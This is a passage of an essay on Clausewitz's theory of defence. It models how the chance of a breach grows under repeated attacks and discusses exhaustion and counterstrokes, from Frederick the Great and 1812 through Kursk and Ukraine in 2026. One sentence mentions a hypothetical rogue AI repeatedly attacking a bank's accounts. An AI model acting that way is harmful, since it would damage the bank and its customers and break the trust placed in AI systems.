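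A breach is not inevitable if the defender learns from each attack. Suppose the first attack has a 5% chance of breaking through, and he improves his defenses after each attack so that the chance falls by a tenth each time, to 4.5%, then 4.05%, and so on. The total chance of a breach never exceeds about 40%, even if the attacks continue forever.

| Number of attacks | Chance of a breach if each attack has a 1% chance | Chance of a breach if the first attack has a 5% chance and it falls by a tenth each time |
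|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 28% |
| 69 | 50% | 40% |
| 100 | 63% | 40% |
| 300 | 95% | 40% |

The defender who improves is in more danger for the first fifty attacks. After that he is safer, and he has about a 60% chance of never suffering a breach, so it is false that he must be breached sooner or later.

But the defense has to improve fast enough. Suppose that the first attack has a 1 in 100 chance of success, the second 1 in 101, the third 1 in 102, and so on. The chance of at least one breach still reaches 50% after 99 attacks and 90% after 891, and it keeps climbing toward certainty. If attacks are independent, a breach is certain in the long run when the sum of their chances grows without limit. If the sum is finite, as it is when the chance falls by a tenth each time, the defender may hold out forever.

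These calculations assume that the attacks are independent, meaning that knowing the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. Real attacks are seldom independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the attacker has a method that always works and a 99% chance that nothing he has will ever work. Before the war, each attack still has a 1% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of 300 attacks succeeds is also only 1%, because either all of them will succeed or none will. An enemy who keeps repeating the same failed assault is close to this case, so the defender has much less to fear from him than the formula suggests.

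An enemy who studies his failures is more dangerous. If his chance of success starts at 1% and grows by a tenth of its value with each attempt, the chance that at least one attack has succeeded passes 50% at the 22nd attack. If it stays at 1%, that happens at the 69th. Clausewitz described attack and defense overtaking each other in turn from the Thirty Years' War to his own day. His account suggests that both sides usually learn, so the advantage depends on which learns faster.

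The calculations also assume that the defender cannot repair a breach. If he can, 300 attacks with a 1% chance each will produce three breaches on average, and he must have the resources to repair them. Russia survived after the French entered Moscow in 1812, but a small state may not survive the loss of its only large city. In some cases between these, the defender recovers but each breach leaves him weaker and makes the next more likely, so his risk grows faster than the formula indicates.

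The number of attacks matters as much as each attack's chance of success. At one campaign a year, 69 attacks would take longer than Clausewitz lived, and his attackers would probably have died, gone bankrupt or changed their minds first. At one attack a day, they would take less than ten weeks. His argument is therefore rather weak for the wars he knew and much stronger against an enemy who can try again easily and often. The rogue AI that attacks a bank's accounts could be such an enemy, if its later attempts differ from the ones that failed.

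A counterstroke is not the only remedy. If each attack had a 1% chance of succeeding, a counterstroke that ended the attacks after the twentieth would hold the total risk at 18%. A peace treaty at that point would do the same, and better fortifications could reduce the risk by making each later attack less likely to succeed. Clausewitz similarly wrote that a defender too weak for an important counterstroke should hold his country as long as possible and wait for his circumstances to improve. Defense alone could not improve them, so he had to hope for a change from outside, through a new ally or the breakup of the alliance against him. A stronger defender could plan on a counterstroke from the start, but both need some prospect that the attacks will end.

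### Which argument carries the most weight

The argument from repeated attack is the strongest of the four because it applies even to a defender who wants only to be left alone. He still has reason to worry about an enemy who will keep attacking. The argument also does not depend on how we define war. Its premises concern the attacker's persistence and the defender's chances, so we can check them in a particular case.

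Failing to follow up a successful defense matters mainly because the enemy may recover and attack again. If he means to, the period just after a repulse may be the easiest time to stop him, so a defender who intends to strike back should be ready before the attack comes.

The argument from repeated attack requires the defender to reduce either the number of future attacks or their chances of success. A counterstroke that burns a depot the enemy can replace in a month does very little to reduce either, even if the depot is deep in his territory. Even an effective counterstroke is worthwhile only if it is less dangerous than continuing to parry. A defender can safely do without one if he has good reason to think that the attacks will stop, that his defenses will improve quickly enough, or that he can survive any breaches.

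## Defending without a counterstroke

Attackers sometimes give up even though nobody has invaded their country or destroyed their army. In Book I, Chapter 2 of *On War*, Clausewitz explained how a defender can bring this about by what he called wearing out the enemy. He judged pure defense much more favorably there than in Book VI. The method, now usually called exhaustion, means making the attacker's sacrifices exceed the value of his aim, without overthrowing him.

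### How resistance can be enough

Governments often make peace long before either side is helpless. Clausewitz wrote that they do so because success has come to look either unlikely or not worth the sacrifice. A government fights for a political aim, and the value of that aim determines how much it will sacrifice and for how long. Once the sacrifice exceeds that value, the government has to give up the aim.

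A belligerent can raise the enemy's price by occupying his land to collect money and supplies, or by striking wherever it hurts him most. Both require an offensive. Clausewitz thought a third way was by far the most important, which is to make the struggle last until it wears down the enemy's strength and will. He reasoned as follows:

1. A small aim takes less force than a large one, so a side that hopes to outlast its enemy should aim for as little as possible.
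2. The smallest possible aim is pure resistance, which seeks no gain at all.
3. Pure resistance still involves fighting, because the defender has to destroy enough of the enemy's power to make him give up.
4. A single act of resistance achieves less than a successful attack would, but it succeeds more often, and time makes up the difference.
5. If the advantage of resisting is large enough to offset the enemy's greater numbers, the length of the war alone will bring his losses to the point where his aim is no longer worth them.

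For this kind of defense to work, the attacker has to decide that another attempt isn't worth the losses. Suppose, for illustration, that he values a province at 100, puts his losses from each campaign at 30, and thinks a campaign has a 40% chance of success. An attempt is then worth 40 to him on average, so he attacks. After two failures he lowers his estimate to 25%. Another attempt is now worth only 25, so he stops, even though his army could still march. If he valued the province at 200, he would carry on. If he valued it at 100 but put his losses from each campaign at only 1, he would keep trying until he thought his chances were below 1%.

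This attacker considers only what he would lose in his next campaign. Clausewitz thought that the losses a government has already suffered also incline it to peace. They can instead make it keep fighting, since a government that has lost 50,000 men may be ashamed to end the war with nothing gained. Exhaustion therefore works best on an attacker who treats his past losses as a warning about future ones.

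### Two chapters that seem to disagree

Clausewitz's argument from repeated attack rested on the claim that repeated failure must lead to exhaustion, but he denied this claim in the eighth chapter of Book VIII. He admitted that the weakening of the stronger side had led to peace in many wars, but he attributed this to the indecision so common in war and did not accept such weakening as the general object of a defense.

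The two chapters are compatible on this point, because a method can often succeed without being certain to. Clausewitz wrote in Book I that exhaustion works if resistance offsets the enemy's numbers, and in Book VIII that a defender cannot be sure it will work.

The chapters also differ because Book VIII compares the two sides' losses, while Book I compares the attacker's losses with the value of his aim. Suppose armies of 100,000 and 50,000 men each lose 10,000 a year. After three years the attacker has lost 30% of his army and the defender 60%, so the defender seems to be losing. But if the attacker will accept losing only a quarter of his army for the province he wants, he gives up during the third year, while the defender still has men in the field. Clausewitz allowed for this when he said that the defender weakens faster only if we set aside the possibility that the attacker reaches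 a turning point.

The book's unfinished state could be used to explain the difference in tone, but it is not a reason to discard the chapter on limited defense. Bassford argues that the published text retained a concept of "absolute war" that Clausewitz had long abandoned, but he finds the term only in the first half of Book VIII, and the chapter on limited defense is the eighth of nine.

In the same chapter, Clausewitz advised a defender too weak for a counterstroke to hold out until political change came from outside. Such a defender could still make raids or try to take a single fortress to offset later losses, but he was mostly trying to gain time.

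Such a defender is in a race. Let *p* be the chance that the enemy breaks through in a given year. Let *q* be the chance that, if he does not, the war ends that year because he gives up or his alliance falls apart. If both stay the same from year to year, the chance that the war ends before the defense does is

*q*(1 − *p*) / (*p* + *q* − *pq*).

| Yearly chance of a breakthrough (*p*) | Yearly chance that the war ends (*q*) | Chance that the defender outlasts the war |
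|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 15% | 57% |
| 10% | 30% | 73% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | 15% | 94% |

If *q* is zero, the defender has no chance of outlasting the war, however small *p* is. Clausewitz's warning in Book VIII applies fully here. If *q* is well above *p*, parrying is a reasonable plan, but it is never safe.

Clausewitz had some grounds for thinking that outside help was more than luck. In Book VI, chapter 6 of *On War*, he argued that defenders can count on allies more than attackers can, because most states have an interest in keeping things as they are. He expected readers to object that Russia, Austria and Prussia had divided Poland among themselves without any other state taking up arms. He replied, with obvious contempt for the Poles, that Poland had long ceased to act as an independent state, and that a country that depends entirely on outside support asks too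 much. So he expected help to go mainly to defenders who could already hold out for some time.

### Frederick the Great, 1759–63

Frederick fought the Seven Years' War against Austria, Russia, France, Sweden and much of the German Empire. He began on the offensive, seizing Saxony in 1756 and invading Bohemia the next spring. After the invasion failed, he made a smaller attack in 1758 on the fortress of Olmütz in Moravia. Clausewitz explained that Frederick did not expect to keep the fortress, but wanted the Austrians to waste a campaign or two retaking it. This attack also failed, and Frederick gave up real offensives because they only left him more outnumbered.

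From then on Frederick held a compact position in Saxony and Silesia, moved troops quickly between threatened points and fought when he had to. He still attacked in battle, but his losses were heavy. At Kunersdorf in August 1759 he was defeated and lost more than a third of his army. At Torgau in November 1760 he won, but lost about a third of his army. Clausewitz wrote that Frederick gradually became more passive as he saw that even a victory brought losses that were too heavy. In his letters to the Marquis d'Argens, Frederick longed for winter quarters and was content if he reached them without serious loss. Clausewitz did not think Frederick's spirit had sunk, because strong positions were good enough against Daun and the Russian commander Buturlin.

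By the end of 1761 Frederick was losing. The Austrians had taken the Silesian fortress of Schweidnitz, and the Russians had taken the Baltic port of Kolberg. Then Empress Elizabeth of Russia died in January 1762. Her successor, Peter III, admired Frederick and made peace in May, and Sweden left the war the same month. Catherine II, who overthrew Peter that summer, did not resume the fighting. Austria and Prussia made peace at Hubertusburg in February 1763. Frederick kept Silesia and gave back Saxony.

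In Book I, Clausewitz credited this result to exhaustion, arguing that Frederick conserved his resources until the allies saw that the war required far more from them than they had expected. This explains well why Austria settled in 1763, when it was alone, short of money, and could no longer expect to regain Silesia without sacrificing more than it was worth. But Russia was winning, and it changed sides because its ruler died, so exhaustion is a poor explanation for its exit. The advice in Book VIII fits that case much better. Frederick's resistance kept him in the war until he was saved by a political change he had not caused.

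Clausewitz replied in Book VI that the moment for Frederick's counterstroke against Austria "had not arrived" before the peace. That reply could excuse any defender, but he offered some evidence for it. He took the peace as a sign that Austria feared losing more territory if it relaxed its efforts. He also thought nobody could doubt that Frederick would have tried to conquer the Austrians in Bohemia and Moravia if Russia, Sweden and the army of the German Empire had stopped acting together against him.

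Much of that condition came true in 1762. With Russia and Sweden gone, Frederick spent most of the campaign recovering Schweidnitz, then accepted a peace that restored the old borders rather than attempt a major conquest of Bohemia. A supporter of Clausewitz could answer that the imperial army was still fighting and that Frederick's own army was worn out. Even so, 1762 came closer to meeting the condition than any earlier year of his long defense.

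Clausewitz insisted that his claim was about the idea of defense. No war can refute a claim of that kind, and a government cannot use it to decide what to do. If we read it instead as a practical rule that a defender who never goes over to the offensive will lose what he has, Frederick's last four years of the war count against it. They are not a pure case, because his defense profited from his conquest of Saxony at the start. He held it for most of the war, drew men and money from it, and could offer to return it in the negotiations.

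### The defender's sword and the attacker's own efforts

Clausewitz distinguished two ways an attack fails. In some wars the defender defeats the attacker in battle, as Frederick did against a fresh army at Hohenfriedberg. In others the attacker ruins his own army through marching, hunger, sickness and the garrisons he has to leave behind. Clausewitz considered the second kind of failure typical of a retreat into the interior, and thought only the prospect of it could justify so damaging a method.

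He did not claim the two were ever wholly separate. A starving invader could usually feed his men if he could spread them out to look for food. The defending army nearby prevents this, so even an invader who turns back from hunger does so partly because of that army.

Clausewitz's clearest example of an attacker ruined by his own efforts is the campaign of Torres Vedras. In 1810 a French army under Marshal Masséna drove the British and Portuguese under Wellington back toward Lisbon. In October it reached the Lines of Torres Vedras, a belt of forts that Wellington had built across the peninsula north of the city. Masséna thought them too strong to storm. He stayed in Portugal through the winter and left in the spring of 1811 with a hungry and much smaller army. Clausewitz wrote that Wellington's sword had no share in weakening the French. That is an exaggeration, since they had lost about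 4,500 men attacking him at Bussaco on the way, though hunger and disease caused most of their losses.

The conditions were unusually good for Wellington. Britain supplied him by sea, and the war in Spain absorbed much of France's strength. His plan required the Portuguese to strip the land in front of the lines, and tens of thousands of civilians died. The defense ended the third French invasion of Portugal in four years, but not the war. Wellington later advanced through Spain into France, so we cannot tell whether the French would have invaded a fourth time had he stayed behind his forts.

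The Russian campaign of 1812 shows the same process on a far larger scale. Clausewitz, who was there, gave these figures for the central French army:

| Stage of the advance | Men | Share of the original force |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 300,000 | 100% |
| Vitebsk | 250,000 | 83% |
| Smolensk | 182,000 | 61% |
| Borodino | 130,000 | 43% |
| Moscow | 90,000 | 30% |

Clausewitz's numbers come from two chapters and are rough, and elsewhere he put the French at Borodino at 120,000. Even so, about four-fifths of the decline came before Borodino, the largest battle of the campaign. He subtracted 13,000 men whom Napoleon had sent elsewhere and calculated a loss of 197,000, of which he blamed less than a third on battles. The French must then have lost at least 131,000 men to hunger, sickness and exhaustion before they began their retreat.

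The Russians had not planned this. They kept retreating because they thought themselves too weak each time they were about to fight. They became clearly superior in numbers only near Moscow. Clausewitz thought that after this, even the French victory at Maloyaroslavets could not change the outcome. He concluded in Book III of *On War* that a country's chance of final success does not always fall as it loses battles, capitals and provinces.

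Russia is thus his best example, yet he conceded that it would have been safe for a considerable time even without taking the offensive. He did not say how long, and we cannot tell, because Russia did continue the pursuit beyond its border.

In Book VIII he drew a different lesson from the same campaign, that a defender cannot gain much without risking much. This is true, but it applies only to a defender who seeks gains. The Russians needed a positive aim because they wanted more than an empty Moscow and a French army on its way home. A defender who wanted only that would already have achieved it.

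The way an attack fails also affects how soon the attacker can try again. An invader who turns back in front of a strong position near the frontier has lost little except time, but one who has lost two-thirds of his army on the march has to recruit and train a new one. A deep retreat therefore gives the defender the best reason to think he can do without a counterstroke, despite the harm it does him. Clausewitz noted that the retreat need not be as long as Russia's, and that 30 or 50 German miles (each more than four English miles) might be enough against a weaker invader than Napoleon.

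### Delbrück's two strategies

The German historian Hans Delbrück (1848–1929) took up Clausewitz's distinction, made in a note of July 1827, between wars to overthrow the enemy and wars for a limited aim. According to the Marine Corps Association's *Annihilation vs. Attrition*, Delbrück derived a kind of strategy from each objective. The strategy of annihilation (*Niederwerfungsstrategie*) aims to overthrow the enemy and has a single pole, battle. The strategy of exhaustion (*Ermattungsstrategie*) aims at an acceptable negotiated peace, and the general moves between two poles, battle and maneuver.

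Delbrück's chief example of a strategy of exhaustion was Frederick, a choice that outraged the historians of the German general staff. They pointed to Rossbach and Leuthen, where he had sought and won decisive battles in 1757. *The Strategic Consequences of the World War* (The American Interest, 2014) convincingly explains the quarrel by noting that Delbrück was discussing strategy in its political context, while the staff historians were discussing operations. Frederick could destroy an army at Leuthen and still have no hope of overthrowing Austria. The same distinction between levels of war explains how he could attack at Hohenfriedberg while defending Silesia.

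Thomas Bruscino, writing in the U.S. Army War College's War Room, wants to abandon Delbrück's distinction. He argues that it presents a false choice, because a general can annihilate an army by attrition or wear one down through a series of annihilating victories. He also blames the terms for muddled thinking before the 1916 German attack on Verdun, which General Falkenhayn later justified as a plan to bleed France to death. A 2012 article in Military Strategy Magazine is more favorable to the distinction. It treats attrition and maneuver as tactical ideas and suggests that annihilation and exhaustion may be more useful at the level of strategy.

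Bruscino is right that the distinction is not a complete list of strategies. His criticism is weaker against the narrower idea that an attacker may stop because the war's losses and expense are too great. But exhausting an enemy is different from defending against him. Falkenhayn attacked at Verdun to exhaust the French, and Frederick invaded Moravia to use up Austrian time. Delbrück made a good case that a war can end without one side overthrowing the other, but he did not show that a side can wage such a war entirely on the defensive.

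### Non-offensive defense

In the 1980s a group of European peace researchers proposed that states deliberately give up the ability to make a counterstroke, an approach they called non-offensive defense. Two of its main theorists, Anders Boserup and Bjørn Møller, worked in Copenhagen. Much of the debate concerned West Germany, where the armies of NATO and the Warsaw Pact faced each other.

An army of this kind would fight hard on its own territory and keep forces for tactical counterattacks to retake ground the enemy had entered. It would do without the long-range strike aircraft, assault bridges and mobile supplies that an army needs to advance deep into another country. The test applied to the force as a whole, so an army could keep some tanks if they depended on depots and infantry at home.

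Boserup built on Clausewitz's claim that defense is the stronger form of war. If so, two neighbors can both be safe, as long as each one's defense is stronger than the other's attack. Suppose each army has a strength of 100 when defending at home and 70 when attacking, so neither can invade successfully. Now suppose both buy equipment that raises their attacking strength to 130. They are still equal, but each can now overrun the other, and in a crisis each has a reason to move first. In Boserup and Møller's view, preparing a counterstroke could therefore cause the war it was meant to win, because the neighbor cannot tell an army built for counterstrokes from one built for invasion.

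Nuclear weapons gave them another reason. Clausewitz never had to consider an enemy who becomes more dangerous as he gets closer to defeat, but a Soviet government that saw NATO divisions advancing on its territory might have used nuclear weapons to stop them. The counterstroke would then have done more harm than the invasion.

The main military objection is that the attacker knows he will not be invaded in return. He can therefore leave his own frontier almost unguarded and send all his forces forward. If he fails, he can rebuild in safety and choose when to try again, and the defender has no means of making him stop. If he takes a strip of land and digs in, the defender needs tanks, artillery and aircraft to drive him out, which are much the same forces an invasion would require. An army too weak to threaten its neighbor may therefore be unable to recover its own territory.

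The supporters could answer the first part of this by planning to inflict heavy losses on the invaders, since an attacker who expects to lose his army at the border can be deterred without a threat to his capital. They had no equally good answer to the second part. The size of a tactical counterattack force depends on how much land the enemy might take, and a force large enough for the worst case will look threatening from across the border.

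The idea influenced policy. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations in December 1988 that he would cut 10,000 tanks and withdraw assault-crossing units, which are most useful to an advancing army, from Eastern Europe. But neither alliance rebuilt all its forces on these lines, and the Cold War ended without a battle in Germany. Non-offensive defense therefore remains a serious argument about how to prevent wars, though it offers much less on how to end one after deterrence has failed.

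### When parrying alone can end a war

Parrying is most likely to end a war when the attacker loses something with each attempt, can give up, and can make peace. The losses matter only in relation to what the attacker wants. Clausewitz mocked half-hearted generals for halting in front of a strong position. They had lost almost nothing, but they wanted so little that this was enough to stop them. Napoleon wanted far more, and he kept advancing on Moscow even as he lost most of his central army.

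Giving up has to be a tolerable outcome for the attacker. Maria Theresa could lose Silesia for good and still rule a great power. In Book I, Clausewitz contrasted a state fighting for its existence with one that a shaky alliance has drawn into an unpleasant duty. The reluctant ally will leave if the defender gives it a decent excuse. A state fighting for its existence may fight on however heavy its losses, so a defender can't count on exhausting it. A coalition is also easier to wear down than a single determined enemy because its members can leave one at a time, as Russia and Sweden did in 1762.

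Some attackers could bear the consequences of giving up but do not recognize when they should. Napoleon waited five weeks in Moscow for Tsar Alexander to negotiate, and the delay helped destroy what remained of the French army. Napoleon's stubbornness made the defense more successful in the end, but it also lengthened the occupation.

Finally, the attacker has to stop in a way that lasts. Clausewitz regarded a war as over once there was a treaty, though he did not think a treaty made another war impossible. He wrote that peace puts out many sparks that would have gone on smoldering, because people on both sides who want quiet turn away from resistance. Prussia and Austria did not fight each other again until 1778, fifteen years after the Treaty of Hubertusburg.

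The French left Portugal in 1811 and Russia in 1812 without making peace, and in both cases the defenders then went over to the offensive. Frederick got a treaty with Austria in 1763 and did not attack. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and Wellington and the Tsar also had larger ambitions than Frederick had by then. But a treaty gives a defender some reason to expect no further attack, even when the enemy still has his army, as Austria did. How far the defender can rely on the treaty depends on whether the government that signs it wants to keep it and can make its forces obey.

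## When to strike back and what it costs

A defender who cannot count on the enemy to tire or to keep a treaty has good reason to consider a counterstroke. But he has the advantages of defense only while he aims to preserve what he has. Once he crosses the border, he is attacking, which is the weaker form of war, and his enemy gains those advantages.

### What the defender gives up

In Book VII of *On War*, which covers attack, Clausewitz named four sources of the defender's superiority. He then asked how much of each an army still has when it has advanced into enemy country, run out of strength and must now defend itself there.

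| Advantage | What it gives a defender at home | What remains at the end of an advance |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Hills, rivers and positions to fight from | All of it |
| A prepared theater | Fortresses and depots close by | Usually nothing |
| The people | Information, supplies and recruits | Less than nothing, because they now help the enemy |
| Awaiting | A chance that the enemy never makes up his mind to attack | Very little |

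The last row depends on the enemy's temperament. A hesitant general may leave a defender alone for months, but he is much less likely to do so when the defender's army is in his own country. Clausewitz thought that Daun, who often left Frederick alone in Silesia and Saxony, would never have done so in Bohemia, which was Austrian.

The defender has an advantage even when both armies stop for the night. He sleeps in a position he has chosen and knows, while the attacker has had to find his way into camp over unfamiliar ground. If both then have to wait for food and reinforcements, the defender has his stores nearby, while the attacker is exposed.

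A defender can therefore win at home and still be too weak to invade, even if his army is now as large as the enemy's.

### The culminating point

An advancing army usually gets weaker. Sieges and garrisons tie up troops, replacements have farther to travel, allies may drop out, and the soldiers may slacken once the danger to their own country has passed. Clausewitz compared such an army to a lamp that burns lower as the oil sinks away from the flame.

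The defender loses strength too. He leaves behind depots and provinces, and he may lose allies or courage. Clausewitz thought that the invader's advantage still tends to shrink, partly because the invader's losses take effect sooner. Losing a province weakens the defender's army slowly, while leaving a garrison there reduces the invader's army immediately.

Most attacks reach what Clausewitz called the culminating point, where the army has just enough strength left to hold its gains until peace. If it goes farther, it risks a reversal, and he observed that the reaction is usually stronger than the original blow. An attacker has no reason to stop before that point just because its superiority is shrinking. Superiority is meant to be used, and it is worth using up the last of it if the enemy gives in that day.

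Clausewitz noticed that this seems to contradict his own theory. If defense is the stronger form, an army that can still advance should have more than enough strength to halt and defend itself. He answered that a defense at the far end of an advance has lost most of what makes defense strong. He also thought that commanders are slow to notice when conditions have turned against them. An attacker with momentum may find it easier to keep going than to stop.

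No one can calculate the culminating point in advance. The commander has to guess whether the enemy's army will stiffen its resistance or collapse after the first blow, whether the enemy's people will give up or fight back in anger, and which other states will be frightened or take sides. Clausewitz believed that most generals stop too early because they fear going too far, while bold ones often go too far.

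A defender who means to strike back has to guess where both sides' culminating points lie. He wants to strike after the invader has passed his, and then he has to stop before he passes his own.

### When waiting stops helping

Clausewitz argued that a defender who has retreated into the interior benefits from delay as long as he is growing stronger and the invader weaker. When that advantage peaks, the defender should act, because he gains nothing more by waiting. Clausewitz gave no general date for this, though he considered winter the natural turning point. A defender who cannot keep the enemy from wintering in seized territory should normally regard that territory as lost. Clausewitz cited Torres Vedras as an exception, because the French wintered there and then left.

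The defender's advantage can peak well before his army is at its largest. Suppose an invader starts with 100,000 men and loses 10,000 a month for four months, until his supplies and reinforcements catch up and he begins to gain 10,000 a month. The defender starts with 60,000 and gains 5,000 every month. After four months he has 80,000 men against 60,000, his largest lead. Two months later he has 90,000, but the invader has 80,000, so a commander who watched only his own numbers would wait too long.

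This rule covers driving the enemy out of land he has taken. Pursuing him into his own country is a separate decision. The defender has to compare the two sides again before making it, because beyond the border the distances and the population put the defender at a disadvantage.

### Kursk, 1943

The battle of Kursk grew out of a Soviet counterstroke that had gone too far. After destroying a German army at Stalingrad, Soviet forces drove west and retook Kharkov on February 16, 1943, but their troops were tired and their supply lines stretched. Field Marshal Erich von Manstein counterattacked within days, and by mid-March the Germans had retaken Kharkov. The front now had a large Soviet-held bulge around Kursk, which the Germans planned to cut off from the north and south.

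Stalin was tempted to attack first. On April 8, Marshal Georgy Zhukov advised him to let the Germans wear themselves out against prepared defenses, destroy their tanks, and only then attack with fresh reserves. Stalin agreed, though he grew nervous as the Germans kept postponing their offensive to wait for new tanks. The delay helped the Soviets more. They dug one defensive belt behind another, laid nearly a million mines and assembled a reserve of more than 500,000 men.

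The Germans attacked on July 5 with about 780,000 men, against some 1.3 million Soviet troops in the bulge. Their northern thrust stalled within 20 kilometers, and their southern thrust stalled after about 35. On July 12, before the southern fighting was over, the Soviets attacked toward Orel, and on August 3 they attacked toward Belgorod and Kharkov. They took Orel on August 5 and Kharkov on August 23. Germany never again launched an offensive on that scale in the east.

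Casualty figures that Russian military historians published from Soviet archives in 1993 show the losses from striking back. The figures include the wounded and sick as well as the dead and missing.

| Operation | Dates | Soviet casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Defense of the Kursk bulge | July 5–23 | 178,000 |
| Counteroffensive toward Orel | July 12–August 18 | 430,000 |
| Counteroffensive toward Belgorod and Kharkov | August 3–23 | 256,000 |

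The Soviets thus lost almost four times as many men striking back as they had parrying. But when the Germans called off their offensive, they had permanently lost only around 300 of their roughly 2,500 tanks and assault guns, and they could have repaired many of the damaged ones. The counteroffensives forced them to retreat and abandon many of these vehicles. Had the Soviets halted in mid-July, they would probably have faced much of the same armor again.

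Kursk is good evidence that an army can use a defensive battle to prepare a counterstroke, but weaker evidence that defenders in general should plan one. The Soviets greatly outnumbered the Germans, knew roughly where they would attack, and could replace losses that would have ruined most armies. They also wanted their territory back, so they had a positive aim from the start.

### Russia crosses its border, 1812–13

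When the remains of Napoleon's army recrossed the Niemen in mid-December 1812, Russia had achieved the negative aim of repelling the invasion. It then had to choose whether to stop there or strike back, which is the choice Clausewitz's theory addresses. Tsar Alexander wanted to advance into Germany, arguing that Napoleon would otherwise rebuild his army and return.

Field Marshal Mikhail Kutuzov, who commanded the Russian army, was reportedly against it. He had some reason to be, because his main army had left Tarutino in October with around 100,000 men and reached Vilna in December with fewer than half of them. Robert Wilson, a British general attached to the Russian headquarters, also reported that Kutuzov said Napoleon's complete destruction would benefit Britain more than Russia. Wilson disliked Kutuzov and wanted him to fight harder, so we should treat his version with some caution.

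Alexander got his way, and the main army crossed the Niemen in January 1813. Political changes had already begun to make up for its small numbers. On December 30, 1812, General Yorck, who commanded the Prussian corps in Napoleon's army, had signed a truce with the Russians at Tauroggen, which Clausewitz, then a Russian officer, helped to negotiate. Prussia became Russia's ally at the end of February. The Russians were advancing among people who mostly welcomed them, so they avoided one of the usual disadvantages of attacking.

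Napoleon was back in Germany with a new army less than five months after the last of his troops had left Russia. He beat the Russians and Prussians at Lützen on May 2 and at Bautzen on May 20 and 21, and drove them back into Silesia. An armistice in June gave both sides time to recover. Austria joined the coalition in August, and in October more than 300,000 allied troops defeated about 200,000 under Napoleon at Leipzig. The allies entered Paris on March 31, 1814.

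The outcome favors Alexander, though by less than the march to Paris suggests. Napoleon's quick recovery supports Alexander's fear and makes Clausewitz's belief that the Russians would have been safe for a long time look optimistic. But Napoleon raised his new army to fight in Germany, against an enemy who was coming to meet him, and nobody can know whether he would have led it across the Niemen again. Kutuzov, who died in April, was right about the risk, because in May the Russians seem to have been at or past their culminating point even with Prussian help. The counterstroke survived because Napoleon agreed to an armistice and Austria changed sides.

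### Ukraine's offensives of 2022 and 2023

Ukraine attacked east of Kharkiv on September 6, 2022, six months into Russia's full-scale invasion. Ukrainian officials had talked openly of an offensive around Kherson, far to the south, and Russia had moved many of its better units there. The front near Kharkiv was thinly held. Within a week Ukraine had retaken Balakliia, Kupiansk and Izium, and by early October it had recovered roughly 12,000 square kilometers.

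Russia responded by escalating, and on September 21 President Putin announced the mobilization of 300,000 reservists. Over the winter, Russian troops built belts of minefields, trenches and antitank obstacles across southern Ukraine, while Ukraine waited for Western tanks and trained new brigades to use them. Both sides gained from the pause, but Russia gained more because it was preparing to defend.

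The Ukrainian counteroffensive began in early June 2023, aimed mainly at the Sea of Azov. It ran into Russian minefields without air superiority or surprise. After nearly three months, the leading troops had taken the village of Robotyne, about ten kilometers from where they had started. By November, Ukraine had recovered a few hundred square kilometers, and its commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, was calling the war a stalemate.

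Ukraine may not have been able to keep attacking in the fall of 2022, even though its advantage was at its peak. Its troops were tired and short of ammunition, and an army that outruns its supplies after a victory can end up like the Soviets at Kharkov in February 1943. The comparison still shows that attacks by much the same army can have very different results within a year, depending on how much time the other side has had to dig in.

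Russia could still attack after each offensive, so neither was a counterstroke in the full sense. Ukraine's invasion of the Russian region of Kursk in August 2024 came closer in form, and took more than 1,000 square kilometers. Russian forces, with North Korean help, had retaken nearly all of it by the following spring, and the invasion did not stop Russia's advance in eastern Ukraine.

### The argument over Ukraine's strategy in 2026

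After the 2023 counteroffensive failed, several Western analysts urged Ukraine to put defense first by fortifying the line it held, sparing its soldiers, and using long-range strikes to increase Russia's losses. This strategy is essentially what Clausewitz described as exhaustion in Book I of *On War*.

Casualty estimates give this view some support. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, put Russian casualties at about 1.4 million by June 2026 and Ukrainian casualties at 525,000 to 625,000, according to Enikos' *Ουκρανία* (2026). But Russia had about three and a half times as many people before the war, so Ukraine's casualties equal roughly 1.3% to 1.5% of its prewar population and Russia's about 1%. Ukraine can use the defender's favorable exchange of losses, but it cannot rely on that alone to outlast Russia.

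Ukraine's shortage of men is also the best argument against large attacks, because a failed offensive would use up soldiers who are very hard to replace. Fakti.bg's *Gen. Andrey Biletsky* attributes the shortage to draft evasion, desertion and anger at the way the army enlists recruits.

The case for attacking has nonetheless grown stronger this year. In *Ukraine Builds New Forms of Offensive Manoeuvre*, Ryan (2026), a retired Australian general, describes two counteroffensives that Ukraine kept very quiet. One retook more than 400 square kilometers in the south, and the other several hundred around Lyman in the east. He considers talk of a stalemate lazy and thinks the war could enter a new phase if Ukraine can teach its whole army to fight this way.

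The eastern operation, called Vivaldi, ran from May to October under Andrii Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's Third Army Corps. His troops recaptured at least 16 settlements although, as he admits, Ukraine was behind Russia in drones, artillery and manpower. He credits surprise, secrecy and changes in how he ran his units. Much the same conditions helped at Kharkiv in 2022 and were missing in 2023. The operation was modest in size, at 277 square kilometers by the Ukrainian army's own figure, reported in Novosti's *Osnivač Azova*.

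Bugayova (2026), in *The US and Europe have a narrow window*, argues more broadly for taking the initiative. She works at the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank that strongly favors supporting Ukraine. In her view, Ukraine has its best opportunity since December 2022, and Russia bombs Ukrainian cities partly to keep Ukraine and its allies reacting. A country that only reacts lets the enemy choose where to fight next. She adds that Ukrainian long-range strikes have degraded at least 30% of Russia's oil-refining capacity. Of Ukraine's current actions, those strikes most resemble a counterstroke because they hit resources Russia needs for further attacks.

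Attacks can also help keep outside support. Major General Oleh Apostol, who commands Ukraine's air assault forces, told reporters that battlefield successes give allies a reason to continue military aid, and that foreign pressure to negotiate could grow without such successes.

The two camps are closer than they sound, because even Biletskyi wants the attacks to serve a limited aim. UNN's *When Russia is losing ground in 5–6 months* quotes a late November interview in which he called a freeze along the current front the most realistic proposal. He expects Russia to consider a freeze in five or six months, once it is clearly losing ground instead of closing in on the rest of the Donbas. He would therefore attack to persuade Russia to stop, which is a negative aim.

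Whether this works depends on how long Russia is willing to keep fighting. Novosti's *ODLUČUJUĆA FAZA SUKOBA KIJEVA I MOSKVE* suggests that Ukraine is planning for about six months while Russia may be planning for years. If Russia cannot take the Donbas this winter, it may keep trying. Novosti is a Serbian newspaper with little sympathy for Kyiv, but it also points to serious risks for Moscow, including heavy losses, fuel shortages and a public that may not see why the war should go on for a few more cities.

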